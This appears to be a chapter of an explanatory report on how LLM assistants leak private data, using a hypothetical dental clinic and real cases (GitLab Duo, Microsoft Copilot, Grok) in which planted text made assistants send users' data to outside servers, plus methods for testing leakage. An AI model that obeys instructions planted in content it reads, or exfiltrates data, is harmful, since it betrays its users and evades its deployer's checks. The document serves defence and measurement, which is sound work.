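When Keller's brother reads her file on her unlocked phone, he has not manipulated anything. The assistant works as the clinic intended and happens to have the wrong reader. Manipulation can cause a leak only if five things are true at the same time:

- The protected data is within the model's reach.
- The application can access more than the person who ends up with the data is allowed to see.
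- Something the model reads can change what it does.
- A channel carries the result to that person.
- The checks miss it.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about prompt injection, gives a shorter list in *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*: tools that can reach private information, exposure to untrusted input, and a way for data to get out. He didn't need to compare what different people may see because he was describing attacks by outsiders, who have no right to any of the data. The clinic needs that comparison because each patient may see only one of the 2,000 records.

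### Removing one condition at a time

The clinic's assistant meets all five conditions. Its login gives it access to every record, the model reads whatever a patient types, the chat window displays the reply, and the output check detects only nine-digit numbers. Suppose a patient called Tom Brandt tries to get the assistant to describe Maria Keller's root canal.

If the clinic gives the assistant access only to opening hours and directions, Brandt learns nothing about Keller, because the model cannot obtain her record. The clinic would have to remove every source that reveals her treatment, including the appointment calendar, and the assistant could then no longer tell patients about their own treatment.

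The clinic can keep that ability if the application fetches only the logged-in patient's record and never lets the model choose whose record to open. Brandt can then get no more than his own record, however he manipulates the model. Ordinary software has to enforce this limit. The system prompt's instruction to discuss only the logged-in patient's record is not enough, because Brandt's manipulation targets that kind of instruction.

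It is much harder to stop the text the model reads from changing its behavior, because the deployer's words and the user's reach the model in the same sequence of text. The clinic could avoid the problem by replacing the text box with buttons, so that Brandt presses "next check-up" and a conventional program looks up the date, but it would then no longer be using a language model.

The channel in Brandt's case is the assistant's reply. The clinic could narrow it by allowing only replies that give an appointment date and time, which cannot contain a diagnosis. Many assistants also have channels that the user does not see, such as sending e-mails or requesting web pages. A clinic whose assistant does not need these can switch them off without affecting the chat.

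Finally, an output check would stop the leak if it detected any statement about another patient, however the model worded it. The clinic's check would need the logged-in user's identity and the contents of the other records, and it would have to succeed every time. The other four changes do not depend on recognising an attempt. For example, if the application cannot fetch a record for Brandt, the record stays private however many times he tries.

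The clinic can also strip the laboratory's discount from the records before they reach the prompt, since no patient needs to see it. It can restrict access to the remaining data by patient.

### Where the data can come from

The system prompt is the easiest source to reach because it is present in every conversation. It is usually the same for every user, so one successful attempt exposes it for the whole service. Its contents are more often proprietary than personal. According to Xakep's *Исследователи обошли защиту Grok и Gemini, отправляя ИИ зашифрованные промпты* (2026), a Russian news report, researchers at the security company Adversa AI extracted the hidden instructions of Google's Gemini, which included a ban on revealing them. Such attacks on Gemini had become much less effective by August 2026, though the researchers did not know whether new filters or a new model version was responsible.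 A deployer can make this kind of leak harmless by keeping passwords and anything else it could not publish out of the system prompt.

When a system retrieves documents, the user's question determines what is exposed, and the user's identity makes no difference unless the developer adds a filter. If the clinic's knowledge base included its contract with the dental laboratory, an innocent question about the price of crowns could put the laboratory's discount in the prompt.

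A search returns a handful of chunks, but a model with a database lookup tool can request one record after another, up to the limit of what its login can access. The database accepts these requests because the login has permission to make them. Some tools also send information, so a connected e-mail account can be both the source of the data and the means of sending it out.

Some assistants keep notes about a user or can search that user's earlier conversations. This memory contains whatever people typed, including remarks about relatives and colleagues, and is not sorted into categories as a clinic's records are. Each memory normally belongs to one account. If the clinic's assistant instead used one memory for all patients, Keller's remark about her toothache could turn up in Brandt's conversation even though the database was locked.

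Training data is different because it is in the model's parameters, which are the same for every user. The deployer cannot use logins to restrict access to part of the model, and it cannot delete a person's data from the model as it would delete a row in a table. The people affected may have no connection with the deployer.

Finally, some models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and some applications display these steps or a summary of them. The model might note in its reasoning that the retrieved record shows Keller's root canal and that Brandt must not hear about it, and then refuse. If the application shows Brandt this reasoning, Brandt learns about the root canal despite the refusal. A check that covers only the final reply will not detect this disclosure.

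### What raises leakage from retrieval systems

Retrieval systems differ greatly in how much they leak. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six published extraction methods on 14 language models. They ran six of the models on four document collections, covering science, medicine, finance and e-mails from the energy company Enron, and the other eight on the medical collection alone. Each method had 200 queries and could see only the system's replies. All tests used public data in an isolated environment.

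To extract a collection, a method must retrieve passages it has not yet seen and word its queries so that the model reproduces them. Zhang and colleagues found that the total leakage was close to the product of the two success rates. One method retrieved about 87 per cent of the largest possible number of distinct Enron passages whether the system used Google's Gemini 3 Flash or Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B. Gemini reproduced retrieved text in 88.5 per cent of the queries and Qwen in 0.5 per cent, so the method extracted 72.3 per cent of the possible passages from the Gemini system and 0.5 per cent from the Qwen system.

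A model's resistance to one manipulation was a poor guide to its resistance to another. A different method made the Qwen model leak in 98.5 per cent of queries on the same e-mails. That method worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in only 4 per cent of queries, but another succeeded in 99 per cent.

Models that scored higher on a standard test of following instructions also tended to leak more, probably because a model that follows instructions well will also follow a manipulator's. The correlation was 0.58, so instruction-following accounts for about a third of the variation in leakage between models. This evidence is only suggestive, since the models differ in many other ways.

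The components that developers add around the model can also affect leakage. A rewriter, which turns the user's question into several better search queries, consistently widened the range of passages that attacks retrieved, and it helped the crudest attacks most. A reranker, which reorders the retrieved passages by relevance, made almost no difference. A summariser, which condenses the passages before the model sees them, reduced leakage considerably but made the replies less faithful to the documents. Part of that reduction may come from how Zhang and colleagues measured leakage. They counted a query only if the reply reproduced more than half of a passage, so they could miss a summary that revealed the important fact in other words.

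Zhang and colleagues also found, on the three collections where they compared the two, that systems whose replies were more faithful to the retrieved text leaked more of it. They describe this as a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. However, their experiments treated every passage as protected and no user as entitled to any of them, as with the employee table in the 2023 test. If the clinic's application retrieves only Keller's record for Keller, she wants a reply that copies it faithfully.

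### Manipulation by the user and by someone else

Brandt manipulates the assistant himself and reads the result in his own chat window. A third party can instead plant text in something the assistant will read later, such as an e-mail, a web page or a comment in a shared document. The victim is the user who then asks the assistant an ordinary question, and the data goes to whoever planted the text.

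Limiting the application to the user's own permissions protects against Brandt but gives much less protection against planted text. Suppose the clinic's receptionist, who needs access to all 2,000 records, has an assistant that can read the clinic's e-mail and open those records. An outsider sends an e-mail containing planted text, and the receptionist asks for a summary of the morning's messages. If the assistant follows the planted text and sends Keller's record to the outsider, it has opened only what the receptionist could open, but the outsider had no access to any records. The relevant comparison is therefore always between the application's access and that of the person who receives the data.

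The receptionist is also unlikely to notice, because she asked for nothing unusual. The planted text may be invisible on her screen although the model can read it, and the assistant may send the data in the background while it displays a good summary. In some cases the user does not need to open the message that contains the planted text. The systems that hold the data are little help in detecting this, because they record a request from an authorised account. Brandt, by contrast, knows what he is doing, and his attempts are in the clinic's chat logs if the clinic keeps them.

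Some attacks fall between the two. A link from a stranger can start a request in the user's logged-in assistant, which receives the stranger's words as though the user had typed them. These cases belong with planted manipulation because the stranger wrote the request and receives the data.

### GitLab Duo, 2025

GitLab is a platform where software teams store code and discuss changes to it. Its assistant, Duo, runs on Anthropic's Claude. *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published in May 2025, describes how the security company Legit Security planted text in a public project, causing Duo to send source code from a private project to an outside server.

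Duo had access to everything its user could see, including private code and confidential issues, the entries where a team records problems such as undisclosed security flaws. It also read comments, descriptions and code that strangers had written. Data could leave through the user's browser, which contacted the outside server when it displayed Duo's reply. GitLab checked the reply and removed dangerous web code, but the check let through the element that made the browser contact the server.

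Legit Security demonstrated the attack and names no customer whose code was stolen. It reported the problem to GitLab on 12 February 2025. GitLab closed the channel by stopping Duo from displaying web elements that could contact servers outside GitLab's domain. According to Legit Security, GitLab also confirmed that it had dealt with the planted instructions.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-46905 · Gitlab · Gitlab Duo* (2025), an entry in the security company's vulnerability database, describes a later flaw, published in November 2025, in which hidden text in comments could still make the assistant leak information from confidential issues. The flaw affected versions up to 18.5.2 and had a severity score of 4 out of 10. The entry does not explain how the information got out, so it is unclear whether the earlier fix had failed or an attacker would have used another channel.

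The official record overstates the first case. *GitLab Duo AI Vulnerability Exposes Source Code and Confidential Data*, an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classes it as an incident that directly caused harm, including the theft of private code. The reasoning for this is labelled as AI-generated and rests on the researchers' demonstration. Under the AI Incident Database's definitions, the case would be an "issue", like the 2023 test. Anyone who counts incidents from such records should first check whether there was a victim.

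### Microsoft Copilot, 2026

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, and press reports about the flaw it disclosed in August 2026 confused them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) places the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses. Microsoft's advisory of 18 August identifies the product as Copilot Web. *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), a notice from Sri Lanka CERT, the country's computer emergency team, specifies the consumer edition, used with personal accounts.

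Opening a link was enough to run an attacker's request in the victim's logged-in Copilot session. The data the attacker could obtain depended on which services the victim had connected to Copilot. Without any, it was limited to what the victim had shared with Copilot, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. For victims with connected services, Sri Lanka CERT lists e-mail content, calendar entries, and the names and summaries of stored files, in addition to earlier conversations and Copilot's saved notes about the user. The attacker gained no permissions the victim lacked. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft Copilot svela l'input segreto che ha permesso di violarlo*, an Italian report, points out that the connected services received requests from a properly authorised identity. The data reached the attacker through Copilot's ability to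 fetch web addresses.

A related flaw let a web page plant instructions in Copilot's memory. TechRadar reports that the instructions survived a password change, so a user who took that usual precaution after suspecting a break-in would not have removed them.

Neither Microsoft nor Varonis, the security company that found the flaws, knew of anyone who had used them against real people. Microsoft marks the vulnerability "Exploited:No", which is some evidence that nobody had, since Microsoft runs the service and can examine its logs. But Sri Lanka CERT warns that the theft would be hard to detect because it resembles normal use. Varonis reported the problem in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its servers about eight months later, without explaining how.

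In early June 2026 Microsoft fixed a flaw in the business version that also began with a click on a link. According to Hardwareluxx's German report *Microsoft 365*, the flaw made e-mails, calendars and stored files reachable within Copilot's regular permissions. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* adds that customers did not have to do anything to receive the fix.

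On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs disclosed flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), an e-mail containing planted text could make Copilot collect documents and financial information available to the recipient and send them to an outside server. The recipient did not have to click anything or open the e-mail, only to make an ordinary request that led Copilot to process it. Microsoft's protection against planted instructions failed to stop the attacks.

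Cato found three separate channels, through Copilot's features for showing images, creating documents and running code. Microsoft closed one in September and the other two in November. Closing any one would have left the others open, but all three arose because Copilot did not reliably separate untrusted text from legitimate instructions. Cato knew of no affected customers. The same team had found a similar flaw more than a year before, and Infosecurity Magazine quoted it as saying that "too little progress has been made".

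### Grok, 2026

Adversa AI tested the web version of Grok, xAI's chatbot. A user asked Grok to summarise a web page that contained planted instructions in a form the filters could not read. Grok then sent the content of the current conversation, along with the user's name, approximate location and subscription level, to a server that the researchers controlled. Xakep reports that the user saw no additional warning.

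All of this was the user's own data, so limiting Grok to what the user may see would not have protected it. Grok needed the conversation to reply, and its tool for opening web pages also served as the channel for sending the data out. The filters checked the page when it arrived but did not check the instructions again after Grok had turned them into readable text.

Some accounts, including Assodigitale's *Grok può esfiltrare dati personali tramite istruzioni cifrate nascoste nel web* (2026), say that the attack could take the user's chat history. Xakep reports that the researchers tested only the current conversation and did not try to reach other chats or Grok's memory.

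The attack succeeded in about 40 per cent of 20 attempts. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. Most failures happened because Grok made mistakes in processing the planted text, not because a filter caught it, so a more capable model might leak more often.

Assodigitale noted on 21 August that nobody had publicly reported a real theft by this method. Adversa AI had told xAI about the problem on 3 June, and xAI's bug-reporting service confirmed the report. The researchers wrote again on 4 and 10 August and received no answer. Xakep found no fix at the end of August, and users had no setting that would block the attack. They could protect themselves only by not asking Grok to summarise pages they had no reason to trust.

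## How leakage is measured

Adversa AI found that Grok leaked data in about 40 per cent of 20 attempts, but that figure covers only one manipulation against one application. Before the dental clinic opens its assistant to patients, it needs to know how often someone could extract another patient's data, and how much they would get. To measure this, the clinic must first decide which data it must protect, who may see it and what counts as a leak.

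### Building a test

The clinic should keep real records out of the test, because every successful attempt would disclose a patient's data to the tester. It can copy the assistant into a separate environment and fill the database with, say, 200 invented patients. Security researchers call such planted items canaries. Because the clinic wrote the records, it knows everything the model could reveal from them. If a value that exists nowhere else appears in a reply, the record almost certainly leaked.

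A good marker is hard to guess and resembles the data it stands for, but these aims conflict. *ContextLeak* (2025), which tests methods for keeping the examples in a prompt private, uses random strings of 64 characters, false statements such as that the sun rises in the west, and strings of rare word fragments. Nobody could guess a 64-character string, so finding one in a reply is close to proof of a leak. But it would not show whether the clinic's output check works, because that check looks for nine digits. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026), a study of small models trained on security-incident data, planted both conspicuously artificial and realistic markers. The clinic could give each invented patient a random nine-digit number, which looks real but which a model has almost no chance of guessing. Treatments and appointment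 times are easier to guess, so they need another safeguard.

An attempt is a message or conversation with a set aim, such as finding out one invented patient's treatment while logged in as another. The clinic should write attempts for each kind of data and each route an attacker could use, including text planted in an e-mail that the receptionist's assistant reads. Because a model can answer the same message differently, testers should repeat each attempt.

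The clinic also needs a rule for deciding whether a leak occurred. The simplest is to search the replies for the planted values. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, removed spaces and punctuation before searching, so that a secret with added hyphens still counted. A search for values will miss restatements, so a person or a language model has to read the replies to find them. The rule must also account for who is asking, since showing an invented patient her own number is not a leak. It should state in advance whether part of a number counts, because testers who decide after reading the replies can move the result in either direction.

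Finally, the clinic needs something to compare the result with. Ordinary questions from invented patients show whether the assistant leaks without any manipulation, for instance by confusing two patients with the same name, and how often the guardrail obstructs innocent users. Running the manipulation attempts with the guardrail switched off shows whether they work at all. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, planted one invented e-mail address in each of 50 documents and sent the application 50 queries, in three runs. They recovered 53 of 150 addresses without a defence and none with a defence that replaced personal details. The zero is informative only because the same queries had recovered addresses without the defence. Most of the queries asked specifically for addresses or identifiers, so the 53 show what a determined person could extract, and ordinary users would trigger far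 fewer leaks.

### Four measures

Suppose the clinic sends 300 manipulative messages, each a separate attempt, and six replies contain a leak. Five of them give the same patient's appointment time, and the sixth lists the treatments of 40 other patients. The clinic also sends 500 harmless requests, and its guardrail blocks 15 of them. The clinic can describe these results in four ways.

| Measure | Formula | Clinic's result |
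|---|---|---|
| Leak rate | attempts with a leak ÷ all attempts | 6 ÷ 300 = 2% |
| Recovery within *Q* queries | distinct protected records disclosed in the first *Q* queries ÷ protected records planted | 41 ÷ 200 = 20.5% for *Q* = 300 |
| False-block rate | harmless requests blocked ÷ all harmless requests | 15 ÷ 500 = 3% |
| Weighted leakage | Σ *wᵢxᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ* | 201 ÷ 3,200 = 6.3% |

The leak rate counts all six replies equally, although the sixth caused most of the harm. The recovery share reflects that harm, but it gives a patient whose appointment time was disclosed the same weight as one whose treatment was disclosed.

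In the weighted measure, *wᵢ* is the weight the clinic gives to item *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the item leaked and 0 if it did not. The clinic gave an appointment time a weight of 1, a treatment 5 and an insurance number 10, so the 200 invented records add up to 3,200. The leaked items add up to 1 + 40 × 5 = 201. A leak of 20 insurance numbers would score 200, almost the same. A patient with a stigmatised illness might think a treatment should weigh more than an insurance number. The test cannot show which weights are right, so the clinic should publish the unweighted counts next to the weighted total.

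Without the false-block rate, an assistant that refuses every request would score best, because it never leaks. The rate depends heavily on which harmless requests the testers choose. A check for nine-digit numbers will look faultless if all 500 requests are about opening hours, but if some come from patients asking for their own insurance numbers, it will block every reply that contains one.

A leak rate depends on what the tester divides by. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests summaries of groups of conversations, found that 51 of 1,835 planted markers appeared in the summaries, a rate of 2.78 per cent. It also measures the share of marked groups whose summary leaks at least one marker. A group with 50 markers counts as a leak even if only one appears, so the same summaries can produce very different percentages.

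*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a common measure of successful manipulation that counts a goal as achieved if any of up to *K* responses achieves it, so the result is a share of goals rather than responses. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, making 90 independent attempts at each goal instead of one raises the reported rate from 1 per cent to about 60 per cent, even though the application is no easier to manipulate.

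### When a test finds nothing

Suppose instead that the clinic makes 300 attempts and finds no leak. The true leak rate could still be above zero. If it were *p*, the chance of seeing no leak in 300 independent attempts would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099, so the 95 per cent upper bound is about 1 per cent per attempt. An assistant with a higher leak rate would leak at least once in 300 attempts more than 95 per cent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of the bound, so the clinic would need about 3,000 attempts without a leak to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

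Tom Brandt, the patient who wants to know about Maria Keller's root canal, can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A test that finds no leaks is thus compatible with Brandt being more likely than not to succeed in an evening. It is also compatible with his having no chance, because the 1 per cent bound is the highest rate the result leaves plausible, not an estimate of the actual rate.

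The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some requests get past a guardrail much more easily than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities that vary from case to case. With parameters of 0.1 and 9.9, the average chance is 1 per cent, but most requests almost never succeed and a few often do. In that case, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request succeed at least once only about 22 per cent of the time, while somebody who switches to a new request after each failure still has the 63 per cent chance. The clinic should therefore report results for each request separately, because one that succeeds in half of its attempts is a serious problem even if the average is 1 per cent.

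Feng and Stiller measured how much a test of limited size can miss. They trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model to retain fictitious 16-character secrets, each linked to a project name, and to refuse requests for them. They then tested each of the 48 combinations of model and secret with the same kind of question in 4,096 wordings. Thirty combinations leaked in response to at least one wording. Testers who tried 256 random wordings on each of these 30 would, on average, have found no leak in 41 per cent of them. Thirteen of the 30 leaked on seven wordings or fewer and accounted for most of the expected misses. Where only one wording worked, testers would have needed to try 3,892 of the 4,096 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. These secrets were in the models' parameters, unlike the clinic's records, but rare successful wordings would be just as hard to find in a test of the clinic's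 assistant.

### Attackers who learn

Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from failures. If the clinic's assistant gives a standard message when the output check blocks a reply and a differently worded refusal when the model declines, Brandt can tell which of the two stopped him and change his approach. Suppose his first 50 attempts each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and what he learns raises the chance to 5 per cent for each of the next 50. His chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ × 0.95⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if the chance had stayed at 1 per cent throughout. A test that uses a fixed list of attempts written in advance cannot measure this increase.

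How much learning helps depends on the feedback the attacker gets. In another experiment by Feng and Stiller, a search program scored each question by how much of the secret the reply contained, then refined the highest-scoring ones. The average share of secrets it had not recovered fell from 82 per cent after 16 queries to 51 per cent after 256. More queries would have lowered that share even without learning. The program also had better feedback than Brandt would, since it could compare each reply with the right answer.

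The experiment with 4,096 wordings allows a fairer comparison. Feng and Stiller ran a selection method that favoured wordings similar to those that had already leaked. With 256 wordings, it found about 28 per cent of all the leaking ones, against an expected 6 per cent for random choice. But it was no better at finding the first leak, and found none in 43 per cent of combinations, against 41 per cent for random choice. The method received only a yes or no for each wording, so it had nothing to learn from until something leaked. A person also reads the refusals, so the clinic should give some testers a set number of queries, let them adapt, and report their results separately from those of the fixed list.

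### Guesses that look like leaks

If a model gives Keller's e-mail address correctly, it may have disclosed a record or guessed the address by putting her first and last names in front of a common domain. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined how often apparent leaks of training data are such guesses. They used three models from the mGPT family, whose training text is public, and collected names, e-mail addresses and phone numbers from that text in 32 languages.

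Each prompt has an overlap score, which is the length of the longest string it shares with the target divided by the length of the target. If the prompt contains a fax number that matches the first nine digits of a ten-digit phone number, the score is about 0.9, and the model has to supply only one digit to produce the phone number.

In the first test, Luo and colleagues gave a model the text that preceded an e-mail address or phone number in the training data and checked whether it continued correctly. The largest model reproduced 527 e-mail addresses (1.08 per cent) and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. The average overlap was 0.90 for the addresses it got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they counted only prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

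They also supplied a person's name, sometimes with another contact detail, and asked for the missing one. The best models recovered 0.06 per cent of the e-mail addresses. About 80 per cent of the successes were Gmail addresses that closely matched the person's name. The few phone numbers the models recovered were all Russian, and their digits already appeared in the e-mail address in the prompt. The models also completed addresses that were absent from their training data when these overlapped heavily with the prompt, which memorisation cannot explain.

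This is strong evidence that simple counts of correct replies overstate what these models remember, but weaker evidence that they remember almost nothing. A model may have memorised an address that can also be guessed from its owner's name, and the overlap rule discards it along with the guesses. Luo and colleagues also studied older models with at most 13 billion parameters and did not use specialised extraction methods. Their result concerns training data, so it does not show that records the clinic places directly in the prompt are safe.

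The clinic can control for guessing when it designs a test of whether the assistant reveals penicillin allergies. If 10 per cent of its patients have the allergy, an assistant that always answers "no" will be right 90 per cent of the time without seeing a record. So the clinic should give the allergy to 100 of its 200 invented patients, chosen at random, and compare the assistant's accuracy with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If 150 answers are correct, the assistant has done as well as if it had looked up half the patients and guessed the rest.

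For models trained on private data, researchers use a measure called exposure, which compares each planted value, or marker, with similar values that were never in the data. For each of its 20 markers, *Decomposing Memorization Reduction* prepared 100 plausible variants and ranked all 101 values by the probability the model assigned them. Exposure is log₂(101) − log₂(rank). A marker in first place scores about 6.7, the maximum, and one in the middle scores about 1. The clinic would need this measure only if it trained a model on patient records. Calculating it requires the model's probabilities, which a provider may not offer.

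### Unreliable judges

When a search for exact values is not enough, testers often ask a language model whether a reply discloses anything. In *PrivacyEvalClaw*, Nakka, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. They sent 25,000 manipulative prompts to each of five models, asking for 70 kinds of personal detail about 50 people, most of them named in the Enron e-mails. Guard models (classifiers built to screen text) and language-model judges then assessed the 125,000 replies.

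The evaluators often disagreed about the same reply. Some could not read encoded text. In one example, a guard model wrongly identified the number 123456789 in an encoded reply that contained the phrase "Aladdin:open sesame". Others read the reply correctly but applied different definitions of a privacy violation, for instance counting general advice on finding someone's data as a disclosure.

Nakka and colleagues then built an agent that calls on 33 tools, including guard models, decoders and detectors of personal data, and asks follow-up questions before giving a verdict. They compared its verdicts with human labels for 350 replies, 218 of which were labelled as disclosures. The table also gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

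| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 12 guard models | 50.7% | −0.02 |
| Best guard model | 69.2% | 0.34 |
| Majority of 5 language-model judges | 70.4% | 0.34 |
| Best language-model judge | 80.3% | 0.60 |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 81.1% | 0.63 |
| Agent using Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.4% | 0.71 |

Most guard models agreed with people less often than an evaluator that called every reply a disclosure, which would have agreed 62 per cent of the time. With the smaller model, the agent's advantage over the best single judge is under one percentage point. The agent cost about 2.6 cents per reply, compared with 0.18 cents for a single question to the same underlying model, so judging all 125,000 replies would cost roughly $3,300 instead of $220.

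Nakka and colleagues base their main claim on a different comparison, in which another language model read the full output of two methods and chose the better one. The agent beat the version without tools in 83 per cent of these comparisons. But the judgment also covered how well each method documented its investigation, and a method with tools is almost certain to do better on that. On the verdict alone, the agent won 47 per cent, lost 27 per cent and drew the rest. When the researchers removed the guard models from the agent's tools, the reduced version won on the verdict more often than the full one.

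As far as the researchers knew, the Enron e-mails did not contain the requested details, so at least some of the replies that human labellers marked as disclosures probably contained invented data. The study therefore measures how well an evaluator recognises a reply that looks like a disclosure. The clinic, by contrast, can check each claim in a reply against its own planted records.

Judges distort the measured leak rate most when leaks are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies contain a leak, and a judge flags eight of them along with 5 per cent of the harmless replies. It will flag about 58 replies in total, giving a measured rate of 5.8 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A person can read those 58 replies and remove the false alarms within an hour or two. Finding the two missed leaks is much harder, because they are among the roughly 942 replies that the judge passed. The clinic should have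 someone read a random sample of those as well.

### Single questions and whole conversations

Most tests send one message and examine one reply, but patients hold conversations. Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, studied how conversation affects the disclosure of training data. They used three open models, GPT-J-6B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, all trained on a text collection that includes the Enron e-mails. From those e-mails they extracted 168,202 addresses and 23,878 phone numbers as targets. They connected each model to a search of Wikipedia passages, after checking that the passages contained none of the targets.

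Each condition had 200 ten-turn conversations, repeated with three random seeds. The count at each turn included only target items that appeared in the reply for the first time in that conversation and were not already in the text the model had received. The sum of these counts over the ten turns is the number of distinct items disclosed in the conversation.

With retrieval switched on, keeping the conversation history in the prompt multiplied disclosure by 3.6 to 4.9, depending on the model. For Pythia-12B, the average rose from 0.33 to 1.16 items per conversation. Keeping only the previous turn raised disclosure to about the same level as keeping the full history. Retrieval reduced disclosure by 74 to 83 per cent when the model saw no earlier turns, but by only 26 to 38 per cent when it saw all of them. Testing with separate questions would therefore have made retrieval look much more protective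 than it is in a real conversation.

Part of this protection did not depend on what the search found. Khaderi and colleagues inserted random Wikipedia passages of the same length, and these reproduced nearly all of the reduction without history and about half to three-quarters of it with history. The effect of history was much less consistent without retrieval. History almost doubled disclosure for GPT-J-6B, made little difference for Pythia-6.9B and slightly reduced it for Pythia-12B. A simple follow-up strategy, adding words from the model's last reply to the next question, led to less disclosure than fixed questions when retrieval and history were both on.

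The rule against counting text the model had already received excluded between 29 and 53 per cent of the matches in the main experiment. Most of these were addresses in the attacker's own first message. Because the model could have copied them from its input, counting them would have overstated what the models remembered.

The clinic cannot adopt this rule unchanged, however, because its patient records reach the model through the prompt. If it excluded everything in the prompt, it would not count any leak from its database. It should exclude only what the user typed and what the user has a right to see.

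Khaderi and colleagues also checked whether guessing could explain the matches. Someone who knew the first six digits of a phone number and guessed the rest would have hit a real one in 4 to 7 per cent of cases, whereas 21 to 41 per cent of the models' numbers were real. Pure guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the matches, although this does not prove that the models remembered each one. Most of the numbers were false, and an attacker without the list of targets could not tell which. The test measures what the system discloses, which is more than an attacker could confidently use.

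All three models were base models, not trained to follow instructions or refuse some requests, so the multipliers of 3.6 to 4.9 should not be applied to the clinic's assistant. The general point still applies, because the clinic's conversation history can contain records as well as remarks. If the receptionist opens Keller's record and then asks about a message from Brandt in the same conversation, Keller's treatment may still be in the prompt. The clinic should therefore test complete conversations and report the leak rate per conversation as well as per message.

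### Reading a vendor's score

A company that sells guardrails might tell the clinic that its product blocks 99 per cent of attacks. If the test was fair, the product stopped 99 per cent of the attempts on a particular list, with a particular model and settings. The figure helps rule out weak products, especially if competing vendors used the same list. It doesn't show whether the attempts that got through would do so every time. If one wording always works, everyone who learns it will get through.

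The score also depends on the prompts the vendor uses in the test. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, tested whether models disclose personal details that a user gave them earlier in a conversation. They compared prompts without examples, prompts with examples of the model refusing, and prompts with examples of it disclosing. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA-2 13B leaked more than the original with the first two types of prompt and slightly less with the third. A vendor could truthfully present either version as the safer one by choosing the type of prompt.

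For training data, Asante and colleagues report a leakage rate that averages how often a model recovers the full e-mail address, the part before the @ sign and the domain. This average credits partial disclosure but can give very different results the same score. A model that always gives the right domain and never the name scores 33 per cent, and so does a model that gives the complete address a third of the time and nothing otherwise. The domain of a clinic's staff addresses is on its website, so the first model has disclosed nothing of value. Their other measure is the share of prompts a model refuses, where higher is better. That is reasonable for requests about a stranger's address but not for a patient asking about her own record.

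A leakage score can improve even when the defence does not change the replies. Li and colleagues inspected the code of six set-ups they had written for their own comparison. In three of the defences, the step meant to change the reply was an unfinished placeholder that returned it untouched. These defences altered only the search, and they lowered a score for how well an attacker could work out which documents were in the knowledge base, from 70.5 to between 41.5 and 59.3, where 50 is chance. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that the replies contained less personal data. Another defence replaced people's names with invented ones, and its score for leaked names fell to zero partly because the scoring program ignored those invented names. Li and colleagues make no claim about released products, but a buyer could not detect either problem from a percentage alone.

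The clinic should ask the vendor which attempts it made, whether the 99 per cent refers to attempts or to goals, who or what decided that a leak had occurred, whether the testers could adapt, and what share of harmless requests the product blocked at the same threshold. If that share is 1 per cent and the clinic's patients send 10,000 harmless messages a month, the product would wrongly block about 100 of them, possibly to stop one or two attacks. Even complete answers would not cover the clinic's own rule about whose record belongs to whom, because the vendor did not have the records or the list of logged-in patients.

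The clinic can answer that part only by running its own test with planted records, and the result applies to the configuration it tested. When Feng and Stiller changed only whether their software processed the questions one at a time or in groups of eight, one of the 48 combinations stopped leaking. A new model version or a different threshold is a much bigger change, so the clinic should repeat the test after each one.

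## Whether a guardrail can be relied on to keep data private

Suppose the dental clinic tests its assistant with planted records and finds that one manipulative message in a hundred still gets it to reveal another patient's data. The clinic could look for a better guardrail or change the application so that no guardrail has to protect those records.

### The argument against relying on guardrails

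After its own three detectors failed in the 2023 test, Robust Intelligence concluded that defenders should remove personal data from the knowledge base or keep the chatbot away from the knowledge base altogether. A language model that does what users ask can restate the same fact in a practically unlimited number of ways, or release it in small pieces, and a check catches only some of these forms. Someone who is refused can try again, and if the data is valuable enough, an attacker can disguise the attempts by spreading them across many automated accounts. A check therefore lowers the leak rate but does not bring it to zero.

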